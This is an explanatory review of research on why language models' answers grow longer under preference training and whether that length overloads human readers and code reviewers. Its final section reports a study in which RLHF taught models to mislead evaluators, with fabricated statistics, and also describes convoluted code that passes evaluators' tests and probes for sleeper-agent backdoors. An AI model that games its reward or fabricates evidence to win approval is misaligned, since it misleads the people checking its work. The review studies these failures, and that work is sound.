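When Singhal and colleagues tried DPO on their three datasets, answers lengthened less, from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, 203 to 248 on Stack and 59 to 68 on RLCD.

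Length explains only part of DPO's gains. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, examined three sizes of Tülu 2, an open model that gave longer answers after DPO. On AlpacaEval, DPO raised the models' win rates by 4.7 to 8.3 points. When Hu and colleagues compared each answer with a reference answer of similar length, the gains were 3.2 to 7.0 points. So length accounted for about a third of the improvement in the smallest model and a sixth in the largest.

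Newer preference data can have the same problem. In *Olmo 3* (2025), Team OLMo found that the chosen answer was longer in a significant portion of its unfiltered pairs, and controlled for length during DPO. The source of the labels can also affect length. In an experiment from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), DPO on pairs labelled by GPT-4o produced answers about 200 characters longer than DPO on pairs in which the larger model's answer always won.

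### Longer answers without anyone's approval

Models can also become wordier when no person or reward model judges their answers. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Its responses grew steadily longer during training, and many researchers took this as a sign that it was learning to reason. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traced part of the growth to a division step in GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek had used.

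GRPO gives each answer an advantage, which is positive if the answer scored above the average of its group and negative if it scored below. The usual formula then spreads the advantage over the answer's tokens:

weight on each token = advantage / number of tokens in the answer

Suppose a model writes four answers to a sum, and training divides each answer's advantage by its length in tokens. Two answers are right and have an advantage of +1, and two are wrong and have an advantage of −1. If one wrong answer has 100 tokens and the other has 1,000, each token of the short one gets a weight of −0.01 and each token of the long one gets −0.001. Training therefore discourages the long wrong answer only a tenth as strongly per token. Among right answers, the same division favours the short one. A model that often fails will drift towards long wrong answers, although the reward takes no account of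 length.

Liu, Chen and colleagues removed the division, along with a second one that gave some questions more weight than others, and called the result Dr. GRPO. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics with each version. At first, responses grew longer with both versions as the model got more problems right. With GRPO they kept growing after the improvement had slowed. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers much shorter, without reducing accuracy. Useful reasoning therefore explains only part of the growth with GRPO, and the formula also made responses longer.

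*RL in Name Only?* (2025) separately reached the same diagnosis. It found that models trained on both right and wrong answers wrote more than models trained only on right ones. The comparison is useful because wrong answers are often longer anyway, if only because hard problems take more steps.

Researchers disagree about how much the division matters in practice. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that right and wrong answers roughly balance within a single GRPO step, so the effect is "not very significant". They found a larger effect in GSPO, a related algorithm that also limits how far each update can move the policy. In practice, these limits discard more wrong answers than right ones, so the remaining updates mainly favour short right answers. When they trained the same model on the same problems, changing only the algorithm, responses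 got longer with GRPO and shorter with GSPO. Adding harder mathematics problems to the data reversed the decline. So even with the same kind of reward, a change in length can come from the training formula or from the problems.

Liu, Chen and colleagues found the same division in five open-source implementations of PPO, although the original algorithm doesn't call for it. One of the five was TRL, the software Singhal and colleagues had used, so some of the growth in answer length in the Singhal experiments may have come from the code rather than from human approval. The code probably didn't cause most of the growth, since the Singhal harmlessness run, presumably with the same software, showed no lasting growth.

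Much of the added text in these mathematics experiments is reasoning that comes before the final answer. A manager who reads only the answer may never see it, but someone checking the reasoning for mistakes has more to read.

### How long current answers are

*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) introduces YapBench, a test that measures only the text users see. It has 304 prompts for which a very short answer is enough. Some are factual questions such as "Who wrote 1984?", some ask for a one-line command, and some are too vague to answer, such as "help" or a row of dots. For each prompt, the researchers wrote the shortest adequate answer and counted how many characters longer a model's answer was.

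They tested 76 models and versions of models. The table shows seven of them, with the median excess in each category and the average of the three medians.

| Model | Vague input | Factual question | One-line command | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 50 | 21 | 87 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 218 | 51 | 23 | 97 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 335 | 87 | 257 | 226 |
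| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 284 | 130 | 442 | 285 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 235 | 303 | 741 | 426 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,200 | 986 | 2,096 | 1,427 |

Half of the 76 had an average excess of more than about 274 characters, or some 45 words. A typical reader takes about 11 seconds to read that much, which is a small burden for one question, but some answers have much more excess. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, responded to the bare prompt "42" by covering a novel by Douglas Adams, the atomic number of molybdenum, the angle of a rainbow and the baseball player Jackie Robinson.

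Borisov and colleagues also plotted verbosity against release date for 57 models and found a slight upward trend, with a correlation of 0.21. Release date explains only about 4% of the variation, and a correlation that strong would turn up by chance more than one time in ten. The least verbose model they tested was GPT-3.5 Turbo, a close relative of the model that OpenAI had criticised for verbosity in 2022. These results don't support the idea that every new round of approval training makes models wordier. They don't refute the experiments on training either, because YapBench compares finished products that differ in many ways and doesn't compare any model with itself at an earlier stage of training.

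The benchmark depends on its creators' view of what is sufficient. Someone who asks for the Git command that shows the state of a project, for example, may appreciate a line explaining the output. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released newer ones. Still, readers are unlikely to need hundreds of extra characters in answers to questions this simple.

### Long legal answers and the charge of padding

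That argument is easier to make for harder work. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models released between February and June 2026 on 413 research questions about US law. One question is whether a haulage company can stop paying the finance company that leased it two refrigerated trailers, now that both trailers have broken down and their manufacturer is bankrupt. The models could search the web and a database of court decisions. Practising attorneys wrote the questions, the reference answers and, for each question, a list of points that a correct answer must contain, with an average of nine points per list. An answer passed only if it contained every point and all its citations checked out.

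The attorneys' reference answers averaged 536 words. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged about 2,320, more than four times as many, and GPT-5.5 about 990. Only GPT-5.4-mini wrote less than the attorneys, at about 350 words, and it had the lowest pass rate, 12.6%. Across the 13 models, those that wrote longer answers tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. With so few models, the margin of error is wide, from roughly 0.2 to 0.9, but the relationship is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

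One possible explanation for the relationship between length and accuracy is that thoroughness takes space. An answer that goes through every element of a statute is less likely to miss the one that decides the case. If the extra words were just padding, we might expect length to be unrelated to accuracy. The grading would reward thoroughness because it gives credit for each required point and takes nothing off for unnecessary ones. This also makes the benchmark a poor test of concision, because a model that can't reliably identify which points matter can include them all without lowering its score, as long as its citations are valid.

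Drozdov and colleagues favour another explanation, that more capable models happen to write longer answers. They point to GPT-5.5, which passed 40.0% of the questions with fewer than half as many words as Claude Sonnet 4.6, which passed 38.5%. The two pass rates are too close to separate statistically, but Sonnet's additional 1,330 words clearly didn't give it a large advantage. Claude Opus 4.8 did best but passed only 42.9%.

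Drozdov and colleagues describe the extra length as "largely structural and expository rather than substantive", based on a reading of answers to the benchmark's five public questions. The models add section headings, explain background law and work through legal elements that nobody disputes, while the attorneys state the conclusion and the authorities that support it. Five questions are weak evidence about all 413 in the benchmark. Whether such material is padding also depends on the reader. A partner who knows the area can do without the undisputed elements, but a junior lawyer who has to verify the advice may want to see each one.

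There is therefore strong evidence that models pad their answers to YapBench's simple questions, but it's unproven that they pad their answers to legal research questions. The correlation compares different models, so it doesn't show whether shortening any one model's answers would make them worse. To find out, researchers could cut the same answers to around 536 words and have attorneys grade both versions. At 240 words a minute, and without opening any citations, a lawyer would take a little over two minutes to read the reference answer, four to read GPT-5.5's and nearly ten to read Claude Sonnet 4.6's.

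## When extra text becomes overload for a reader or a review team

Extra text causes information overload only if it makes a reader's decisions worse. A lawyer who spends ten minutes reading an answer that could have taken two has lost eight minutes, but may still decide correctly. To test for overload, we would keep the question, the work under review and the reader's available time the same, add material, and count the wrong decisions. Neither longer reading times nor annoyance would be enough to show overload, because a reader may use the extra minutes well, and people can resent a long report and still judge it correctly. Readers can also miss a mistake in a long report they enjoy.

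Suppose the reader has to accept or reject an AI system's answers. Two figures then describe their decisions: the share of right answers they accept, and the share of wrong answers they accept, which is the false positive rate. Extra text could raise the false positive rate by persuasion, if a long explanation looks like the product of careful work. It could also exhaust the reader's attention, so that they stop checking. A persuaded reader accepts more answers of both kinds, while an exhausted reader gets worse at telling them apart. These made-up figures illustrate the difference:

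| Reader | Accepts right answers | Accepts wrong answers | Correct decisions if half the answers are right | Correct decisions if 90% are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra text | 70% | 40% | 65% | 69% |
| Persuaded | 80% | 52% | 64% | 77% |
| Exhausted | 60% | 50% | 55% | 59% |

Persuasion barely changes the total when half the answers are right. When 90% are right, it improves the total because the reader rejects fewer good answers. But the persuaded reader also accepts 52 of every 100 wrong answers instead of 40, so whether their decisions have got worse depends on how much harm a missed mistake does. Exhaustion makes decisions worse in both columns.

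These figures alone can't identify the cause. An explanation that distracts a reader from the faulty step would also make right and wrong answers harder to tell apart, even if the reader weren't tired. If readers start catching mistakes again after being given more time or a rest, limited attention was probably the cause.

### What longer explanations do to one reader

In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir and colleagues (2023) examined ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from a programmers' forum and found that 52% contained incorrect information and 77% were verbose. Programmers who compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones overlooked the incorrect information 39% of the time. They also preferred ChatGPT's answers 35% of the time, partly because these seemed comprehensive. The study didn't test shorter versions of the same answers, so we can't tell from it whether verbosity caused the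 oversights.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, varied the length of AI responses. In one experiment, 179 people read exam or trivia questions with an AI model's answer and estimated the chance that the answer was right. Some answers came with only a statement of how sure the model was (median length nine words), such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". Others came with a short explanation (24 to 34 words, depending on the model) or a long one (64 to 115 words).

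People were more confident in an answer after a short explanation than after a bare statement, and most confident after a long one, but they did not get better at recognising wrong answers. Steyvers and colleagues measured this ability with the AUC, the chance that someone gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, and the statistical test favoured no difference by about four to one.

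This is good evidence that the text persuaded readers, since their confidence rose but their ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones didn't. It is weak evidence about whether the text exhausted them. Even a 115-word explanation takes only about half a minute to read, and most participants knew too little about the subjects to judge the answers, so that ability had almost no room to fall. When participants in the multiple-choice experiments answered the questions themselves, they agreed with the model 82% of the time.

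The wording of an explanation also mattered. Steyvers and colleagues simulated using "I am not sure" only when the model's internal confidence was low, and "I am sure" only when it was high. People's estimates then followed the model's accuracy more closely. Their own answers to the questions didn't improve, presumably because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell a non-expert what the right one is.

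A more recent experiment comes closer to the test for overload. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, gave 24 professionals 15 items from a well-known test of critical thinking, each with an analysis and a conclusion by GPT-5. In seven of the 15, the researchers planted an error by changing the conclusion and leaving the reasoning intact. The outputs ran from 42 to 150 words, and the researchers sorted them into three bands by length. The table gives their statistical model's estimates.

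| Length of output | Wrong outputs caught (95% interval) | Right outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% (13–42%) | 72% |
| Medium | 54% (36–71%) | 81% |
| Long | 31% (17–49%) | 80% |

The drop from 54% to 31% is consistent with overload, since participants caught fewer errors when they had more to read, but it is weak evidence. The intervals overlap, and with only seven wrong outputs across three bands, each figure in the first column is based on two or three questions. Each question also appeared at only one length, so one unusually tricky question among the long outputs could account for much of the drop.

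Fatigue seems an unlikely cause, since the longest output takes less than 40 seconds to read, but Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the amount of text from the effects of reading time or fatigue. Participants often wrote that the reasoning looked sound but the conclusion contradicted it. Many still deferred to the conclusion, even though they had apparently read the decisive passage.

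Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested longer texts in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They recruited high-school graduates to judge an AI model's answers to problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant saw four right answers and four wrong ones, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. One group of 25 people saw only the answers. Four other groups of 25 each saw one kind of additional text: the model's reasoning trace (the text it generates before it answers), a summary of that trace, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against it.

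| Material shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments make people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. The table supports this only in part. One-sided arguments raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong ones by 4. Traces raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. Each percentage rests on roughly 100 judgements, so chance alone could produce a difference of up to about 14 points. The traces therefore had no clear effect on whether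 people rejected wrong answers.

Comparing the full trace with its summary, which the researchers capped at 250 words, gives a rough test of the effect of length. People who saw the trace were slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones, though the difference was well within the margin of error. If the longer text had overloaded them, they should have done worse. People who saw arguments on both sides had up to 500 words to read, twice the limit for the one-sided argument, and they accepted the fewest wrong answers. In this experiment, the content of the extra text seems to have mattered more than the amount, and readers benefited from seeing reasons for doubt.

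Participants judged answers less accurately when they found the trace helpful. They accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly in those cases, compared with 36% accepted and 67% judged correctly when they found the trace unhelpful. Palod and colleagues also summarise an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues, which found that explanations increased people's reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced their reliance on wrong ones.

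These experiments are fair evidence that explanations persuade, and Steyvers and colleagues show that longer ones persuade more. The evidence for exhaustion is much weaker, but none of the experiments tested it well. Participants never had more text than they had time to read, as someone does when they receive ten 600-word reports and have ten minutes to spare.

### Longer items and more items

Software teams routinely face that situation. A developer who wants to change a program usually submits a pull request, a set of edits that a colleague reads and then approves or sends back. Companies keep detailed records of these reviews, so code review is probably the best place to observe people who have to check large amounts of AI-assisted work.

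A review team can have too much to read because each item is long or because there are many items, and both have happened at Meta. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of significant lines in the average change merged by a person rather than an automated system rose by 105.9% in a year. The number of changes per developer rose by 51%. The paper attributes more than 80% of the growth to AI agents. Over the same period, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

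Either increase alone could have overloaded a team. Suppose reviewers have 40 hours a week in total and receive 100 changes a week that take 20 minutes each. They need 33 hours and can keep up. With 51% more changes, they would need 50 hours. If each change instead took 106% longer to read, they would need 69 hours, and with both increases, 104. Review time probably isn't exactly proportional to length, since opening a change and recalling its purpose takes a few minutes however short it is, and a long block of routine edits can go quickly.

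Other evidence on the size of changes is mixed. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) cites an analysis by DX, a company that studies developer productivity, which found that the median pull request grew by 64% and that the number of pull requests also rose. Jellyfish, which sells engineering analytics, found that pull requests written with AI assistance contained 18% more code on average.

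*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a study of about 100,000 developers, shows the largest gap between growth in lines of code and growth in the number of items submitted or published. Developers who adopted agents that work alongside them wrote 741% more lines of code but submitted only 65% more pull requests and published 20% more releases, according to a summary in *到处都是AI，到底生产力在哪儿* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. If all of that code had gone through pull requests, the average pull request would have become about five times as long. Developers can also add code without a pull request, so the actual increase in length may be much smaller.

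Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used Jellyfish's data to study 718 firms. Firms adopted AI tools at different times, so the researchers could compare changes at recent adopters with changes at firms that hadn't yet adopted them. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, attracted more comments and more often ended in a request for revisions. The firms produced code faster, but slower reviews held up much of the gain.

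Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated article about the study, reports that pull requests stayed about the same size while revision requests per pull request nearly doubled. It suggests that the drafts had got worse, and adds that firms may have tightened their approval rules after outages. If the article is accurate, the extra work at these firms may have come from more numerous or poorer submissions rather than longer ones.

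### Whether reviewers miss more

A growing queue counts as overload only if the reviewers' decisions get worse. The catch rate, the share of faults in the submitted work that reviewers find, measures this. More faults in the finished product wouldn't prove that decisions had got worse, because the submitted work may also have contained more faults. Suppose reviewers used to receive ten faults a month and caught seven, so three got through. If AI-assisted drafts now contain twenty faults a month and reviewers catch fourteen, six get through, but the catch rate is still 70%.

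Chen and Stratton found that reviewers at these firms asked for more revisions and wrote more comments. Tired reviewers who approved changes without checking them carefully would do less of both, so the findings don't seem to show that reviewers caught a smaller share of faults. The added work would make review a bottleneck, which is expensive but can leave the quality of decisions intact. The reviewers may still have missed a larger share of the faults if the number of faults grew even faster than the number of comments.

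Developers report that their reviews have suffered. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large software company. Three of the four researchers work at Microsoft. The table shows how many respondents met each problem in about half or more of their recent reviews, and how many said it had become more or less common since AI-assisted coding began. Between 242 and 317 people answered each question about change over time.

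| Problem | At least half the time | More common now | Less common now |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| Pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| Review less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| Code that was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| The author couldn't explain the change | 24% | 49% | 26% |
| The description lacked needed context | 33% | 20% | 47% |

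Newman and colleagues distinguish strain within a change, which comes from its size, from strain between changes, which comes from their number. They found that both had increased. Among respondents, 56% said that keeping up with the volume of reviews had become harder, while 22% said it had become easier. Similarly, 56% agreed that code review left them more mentally drained than before, and 24% disagreed. One interviewee, after being asked to stay in full control, no longer had the patience to read line by line.

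The survey's closest evidence of worse decisions is less thorough reviews, but a reviewer can skim a change and still judge it correctly. About 9% of the developers who received the survey answered it, and those with the heaviest loads may have been more likely to respond. Nearly half of the respondents said that changes were now less likely to lack needed context, perhaps because AI tools write fuller descriptions, so some of the extra text seems useful.

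Reviewers may lack the text they need. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries and call the extra work that AI-written changes create "reviewability debt". They mean that nobody has explained why the change is needed, shown that it works or taken responsibility for it, so the reviewer has to make up for what is missing. A 300-line change without a stated purpose can take longer to judge than a 600-line change with one, and shortening the 300-line change wouldn't help much.

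Many teams now also use AI to review code, which gives people more text to read. In the Newman survey, 53% said that AI review comments were too verbose or complex at least half the time, and 39% said that there were too many comments at least half the time. Developers who used AI for reviewing found it slightly harder to keep up than those who didn't (a correlation of 0.16), but this may be because developers with the longest queues are more likely to turn to AI for help. Most users were pleased with it, and 78% thought it had improved the quality of their reviews, while 4% thought it had made them worse.

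*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter from open-source AI projects. Human comments per thousand lines fell for every type of pull request, including those with no trace of AI use. This doesn't clearly show that review got worse. People may have been reading less closely, but the rate would also fall if changes got longer, code got cleaner, or people left minor complaints to AI reviewers.

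In the same data, people reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and this share held steady throughout. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI use. This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, so it came largely from people who submit many pull requests. Among accounts with very many submissions, the review rate was below 30%. This suggests that the number of pull requests affected review rates more than their length did, although reviewers may also have trusted some of those accounts or considered their changes routine.

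Two further studies give mixed evidence. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that agent-written pull requests in public repositories are less likely to be reviewed than human ones, though the difference has been shrinking. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests were merged faster on average than people's. This may just be because the agents' tasks were simpler. Careless reviewing is a less likely explanation, because pull requests from four of the five agents also drew more comments than people's did.

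These figures show that review teams have more to read and that many reviewers feel strained. None of them measures the share of faults reviewers catch, and the evidence that this share has fallen consists mostly of reviewers' own impressions.

### Cheap code as a rival explanation

Even if review teams are overloaded, approval-seeking training might have nothing to do with it. An agent can write in minutes what used to take a developer a day, while careful review takes about as long as before, so the queue would fill even if no model had ever been rewarded for writing more. The hypothetical team above fell behind when it received 51% more changes of the same length.

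AI agents can also make each change longer. A developer who writes code by hand has a reason to keep a change small, because every line takes effort. With an agent, they can attempt a larger feature, add tests they would once have skipped, or submit a rambling first draft without editing it. Meta's 106% therefore doesn't show how much of the extra code was unnecessary. Oversized changes also predate AI agents. Houck cites a 2016 Microsoft study in which 911 developers ranked review size among their three main difficulties.

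Demirer and colleagues find support for this explanation in how poorly AI output replaces human work in later stages. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means roughly that if AI effort becomes 10% cheaper relative to human effort, firms use only about 2.5% more of it per unit of human effort. More code adds little to what reaches users unless there are also more people to review, integrate and release it.

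Managers can create the same pressure by setting targets. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company that told its developers to double their output with AI. The company wanted more work rather than wordier work. According to Newman and colleagues, the review load rose with output, and AI review largely replaced human review.

Lamb (2026), in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, describes this problem at Apache DataFusion, an open-source database query engine that volunteers help maintain. Open pull requests rose from about 300 in the summer to 500 by mid-October. One account submitted 12 pull requests in under three hours. Lamb argues that the main problem is an imbalance of effort, because a short prompt can produce a change that takes someone else far longer to review. DataFusion responded by limiting contributors without write access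 to three open pull requests at a time.

Some of the submissions were also much longer than they needed to be. Lamb asked one author to read the "wall-of-text" comments in their code and put them in their own words, and the change shrank by about 24%, from 1,526 added lines to 1,164. Another change shrank by about 84%, from more than 1,200 lines to 191, partly because the final version used a more compact kind of test. Lamb chose these two cases as examples of successful editing, so we can't infer from them how much padding a typical change contains.

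Lamb also reports that maintainers increasingly approve changes based only on an AI agent's approval, and believes that the code has become worse. This is the clearest claim in the evidence on code review that overload leads to worse decisions, but it is one maintainer's observation. The ease of producing changes could also explain it at least as well as length bias, because a maintainer with 500 open requests has a reason to rely on an agent even if every request is concise.

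### Data that would separate the two causes

An experiment could vary the length and number of code changes independently. Researchers would take real AI-written changes, plant known faults in some of them, and have experienced developers prepare shorter versions that work the same way and keep the faults visible. Reviewers would have two hours to review either 10 or 30 changes, in either the original or the shortened form. Researchers would measure the share of planted faults that each of the four groups catches.

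If length is the main problem, the shorter versions should raise the catch rate even for reviewers with only ten changes. If the number of changes is the main problem, reviewers with ten should do much better than those with thirty, whichever version they read. A third possibility, which seems quite likely, is that shortening makes little difference with ten changes but a large difference with thirty, because unneeded text does harm only when time is scarce. Reviewers should also record which changes they opened, so that researchers can distinguish faults that were read and accepted from faults that nobody reached.

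Companies could learn something similar from their own rules. A cap on open pull requests, like DataFusion's, reduces the number of items, while a size limit reduces their length. In the Newman survey, 18% of respondents had used or seen size limits. A company could introduce one of these rules in some teams before others and compare the teams' catch rates. However, authors may respond to a size limit by splitting one long change into several short ones, which would give reviewers more items instead of longer ones.

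Even if shorter code changes clearly helped reviewers, that wouldn't show that training on human approval had made a model's changes longer. To test that, researchers would need two versions of a coding model that share a starting point and differ only in whether the reward in later training favours length. They would give both versions the same tasks and compare only changes that pass the same tests. If the version rewarded for length wrote longer changes and reviewers caught fewer faults in them, researchers could attribute both results to the training.

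## Wrong answers that people approve more often after training

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two small language models on stand-ins for human approval and asked people to judge outputs from before and after training. The training rewarded convincing answers rather than long ones. People accepted many more of the wrong outputs after training. Wen and colleagues call this unintended sophistry because nobody had set out to make wrong outputs more convincing. A later re-examination found serious faults in the training, and only part of the result still holds.

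### Three rewards and two tasks

The experiment involves three rewards. The true reward is whether an output is correct. The human reward is whether a person with limited time judges it correct. The proxy reward is an automatic score that imitates the human reward, because asking a person to judge every output during training would cost too much. Training directly optimizes only the proxy reward. Suppose hurried people trust an argument more when it contains quotations, and the proxy also scores such arguments higher. Training will then produce arguments full of quotations, which will raise both the proxy and human rewards but may not make the outputs correct more often.

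In the reading task, Llama 2 7B answered a question about a passage by choosing between two possible answers, then wrote an argument for its choice. The questions came from QuALITY, a dataset whose passages average about 5,000 tokens. Wen and colleagues tried two proxies here, a reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and a general reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena.

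In the programming task, Deepseek-Coder 7B wrote Python solutions to problems from APPS, a dataset of coding challenges. A solution was correct if it passed all of the problem's unit tests (34 on average), each of which runs the program on one input and checks the output. Wen and colleagues lacked a large set of human judgements for this task, so they based the proxy on a pilot study in which people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. In training, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests. This proxy's correlation with evaluators' judgements was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between evaluators (0.63).

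Thirty-five people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students, judged the arguments. They could read the passage and had three minutes per question. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Neither group knew whether an output came from before or after training, and both were paid more for correct judgements. Wen and colleagues had also dropped candidates who blindly agreed with the model in a trial round.

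At 240 words a minute, a person reads 720 words in three minutes, or about a fifth of a typical passage. The evaluators in the reading task therefore had more text than they could read even before the training.

### More approval without more correctness

The table gives the change in how often people judged an output correct, the false positive rate, and the share of all judgements that were mistaken.

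| Task and proxy reward | Approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after | Mistaken judgements, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate only from questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so a change in the mix of questions can't explain the increases. With about 100 such questions per setting, chance could account for a difference of about 13 points, but all three increases are larger than that.

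In the reading task, the share of mistaken judgements rose by 7 to 16 percentage points. About half of the answers were right, so this share would have barely changed if people had just become more likely to approve any answer, right or wrong. The rise means that they had become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the first setting, they misjudged more than half of the answers.

The decline doesn't seem to come from laziness. Evaluators in the reading task used the full three minutes for both versions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. It also doesn't come from a few gullible people, since the error rate rose for 71% and 76% of the evaluators in the two reading settings and for nine of the ten programmers. Limited attention could still be a cause, because evaluators might do better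 with more time, and Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limit.

In a control experiment, the reward was true correctness. The models then gave more correct outputs, approval rose slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than with the proxy rewards. In the reading task, evaluators often marked themselves as unsure, because the reward depended only on the chosen answer and not on how well the model argued for it. Reinforcement learning alone therefore doesn't explain the result, and the flaws in the proxy rewards seem to have mattered.

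In most earlier work on misleading AI, researchers deliberately made a model deceptive by telling it to deceive people, training it on bad examples or using a reward designed for abuse. Wen and colleagues call this intended sophistry. One example is the sleeper agent, a model trained to write flawed code whenever a certain trigger appears in the prompt. A probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, had identified the sleeper agent's flawed programs almost perfectly (an AUC of 0.993). When Wen and colleagues tested this method on the approval-trained model, even an improved probe did little better than guessing.

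Wen and colleagues conclude that detectors tested on planted deception may fail on unplanned deception. Another possible explanation is that the probe had detected traces of the sleeper agent's trigger. A small model that writes a faulty program by accident may have no internal sign of the fault for a probe to find.

### A misleading argument and an unreadable program

One reading question asked what redirecting funds might lead to in connection with open-access journals, which are free to read. The options were that publications could improve overall (A) or that publishers would have more money (B). The model wrongly chose B both before and after training. Its first argument was that publishers would no longer need to charge readers, so they could spend the money they would have made from subscriptions. A reader can see that this makes no sense, because publishers that stop charging for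 subscriptions don't have that money.

After training, most of the argument looked like quotations from the article. They described a 2006 study in which two named researchers estimated the gain from open access at $1.7 billion a year for the UK economy and $16 billion for the US. Wen and colleagues say the model fabricated this evidence. The evaluator agreed with the answer and cited the statistics as a reason. Even genuine figures of this kind would not have supported B, because they concern national economies, not publishers' income.

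One of the programming problems gives a list of numbers, each either 1 or −1, and several ranges of positions in the list. For each range, the program must determine whether rearranging the whole list could make the numbers in that range add up to zero. This is possible if the range has an even number of positions and the list has enough 1s and −1s to fill half the range with each.

Before training, the model put its test in a separate function called "check", which added the numbers at the two ends of the range and ignored everything between them. The program was wrong but passed 58.3% of the official tests. The evaluator could find the mistake easily because the logic was all in one short, clearly named function.

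The program that the model wrote after training defined no functions. It sorted the ranges, ran one loop inside another, kept a counter that it never used and compared a running total with a single number from the list. It passed only 26.8% of the official tests but every test the evaluator wrote. Someone who can't follow a program's logic has to rely on tests, and training had rewarded the model for writing programs that passed simple tests.

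### Length or density

In these examples, the argument grew from about 105 words to more than 170, and the program grew from 16 lines to 24. But Wen and colleagues chose the examples to show how evaluators were misled, and they don't report average output lengths before and after training. We therefore can't tell whether the trained models generally wrote more.

After training, incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and higher cyclomatic complexity, which is a count of the independent routes through a program. Both changes make code denser and can happen even when a program gets shorter, so rewarding short programs could make the problem worse.

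When comparing their work with earlier studies, Wen and colleagues class the lengthy answers in Singhal and colleagues' study as unintended but not misleading, reasoning that people can usually spot such faults and reject the output. But elsewhere in the paper they include verbosity among the qualities that lead hurried people to approve flawed answers. The second view fits better with the finding that longer explanations make readers more confident without helping them recognise wrong answers.

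The added length may also have been a by-product of persuasion, since invented quotations make an argument longer. To test this, researchers could shorten the trained model's arguments to the length of those written before training, keep the invented evidence, and have new evaluators judge the shortened and full-length versions. If people accepted as many wrong answers with the shortened arguments, the invented evidence would be what persuaded them, and the extra words would matter little.

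### Training without the passage

The average QuALITY passage doesn't fit into Llama 2, which can process at most 4,096 tokens at once. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the published code dealt with this by keeping only the first 482 tokens of each passage, less than a tenth of the average length. They asked GPT-4o whether the shortened text was enough to determine the right answer, and it judged the text insufficient for 86% to 89% of the questions.

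The reward models never received the passage. An appendix to the original paper supports this, as it lists the question, the answer options and the argument as training inputs, but not the passage. So the model usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't check whether it had. Training could improve little except how convincing an argument sounded.

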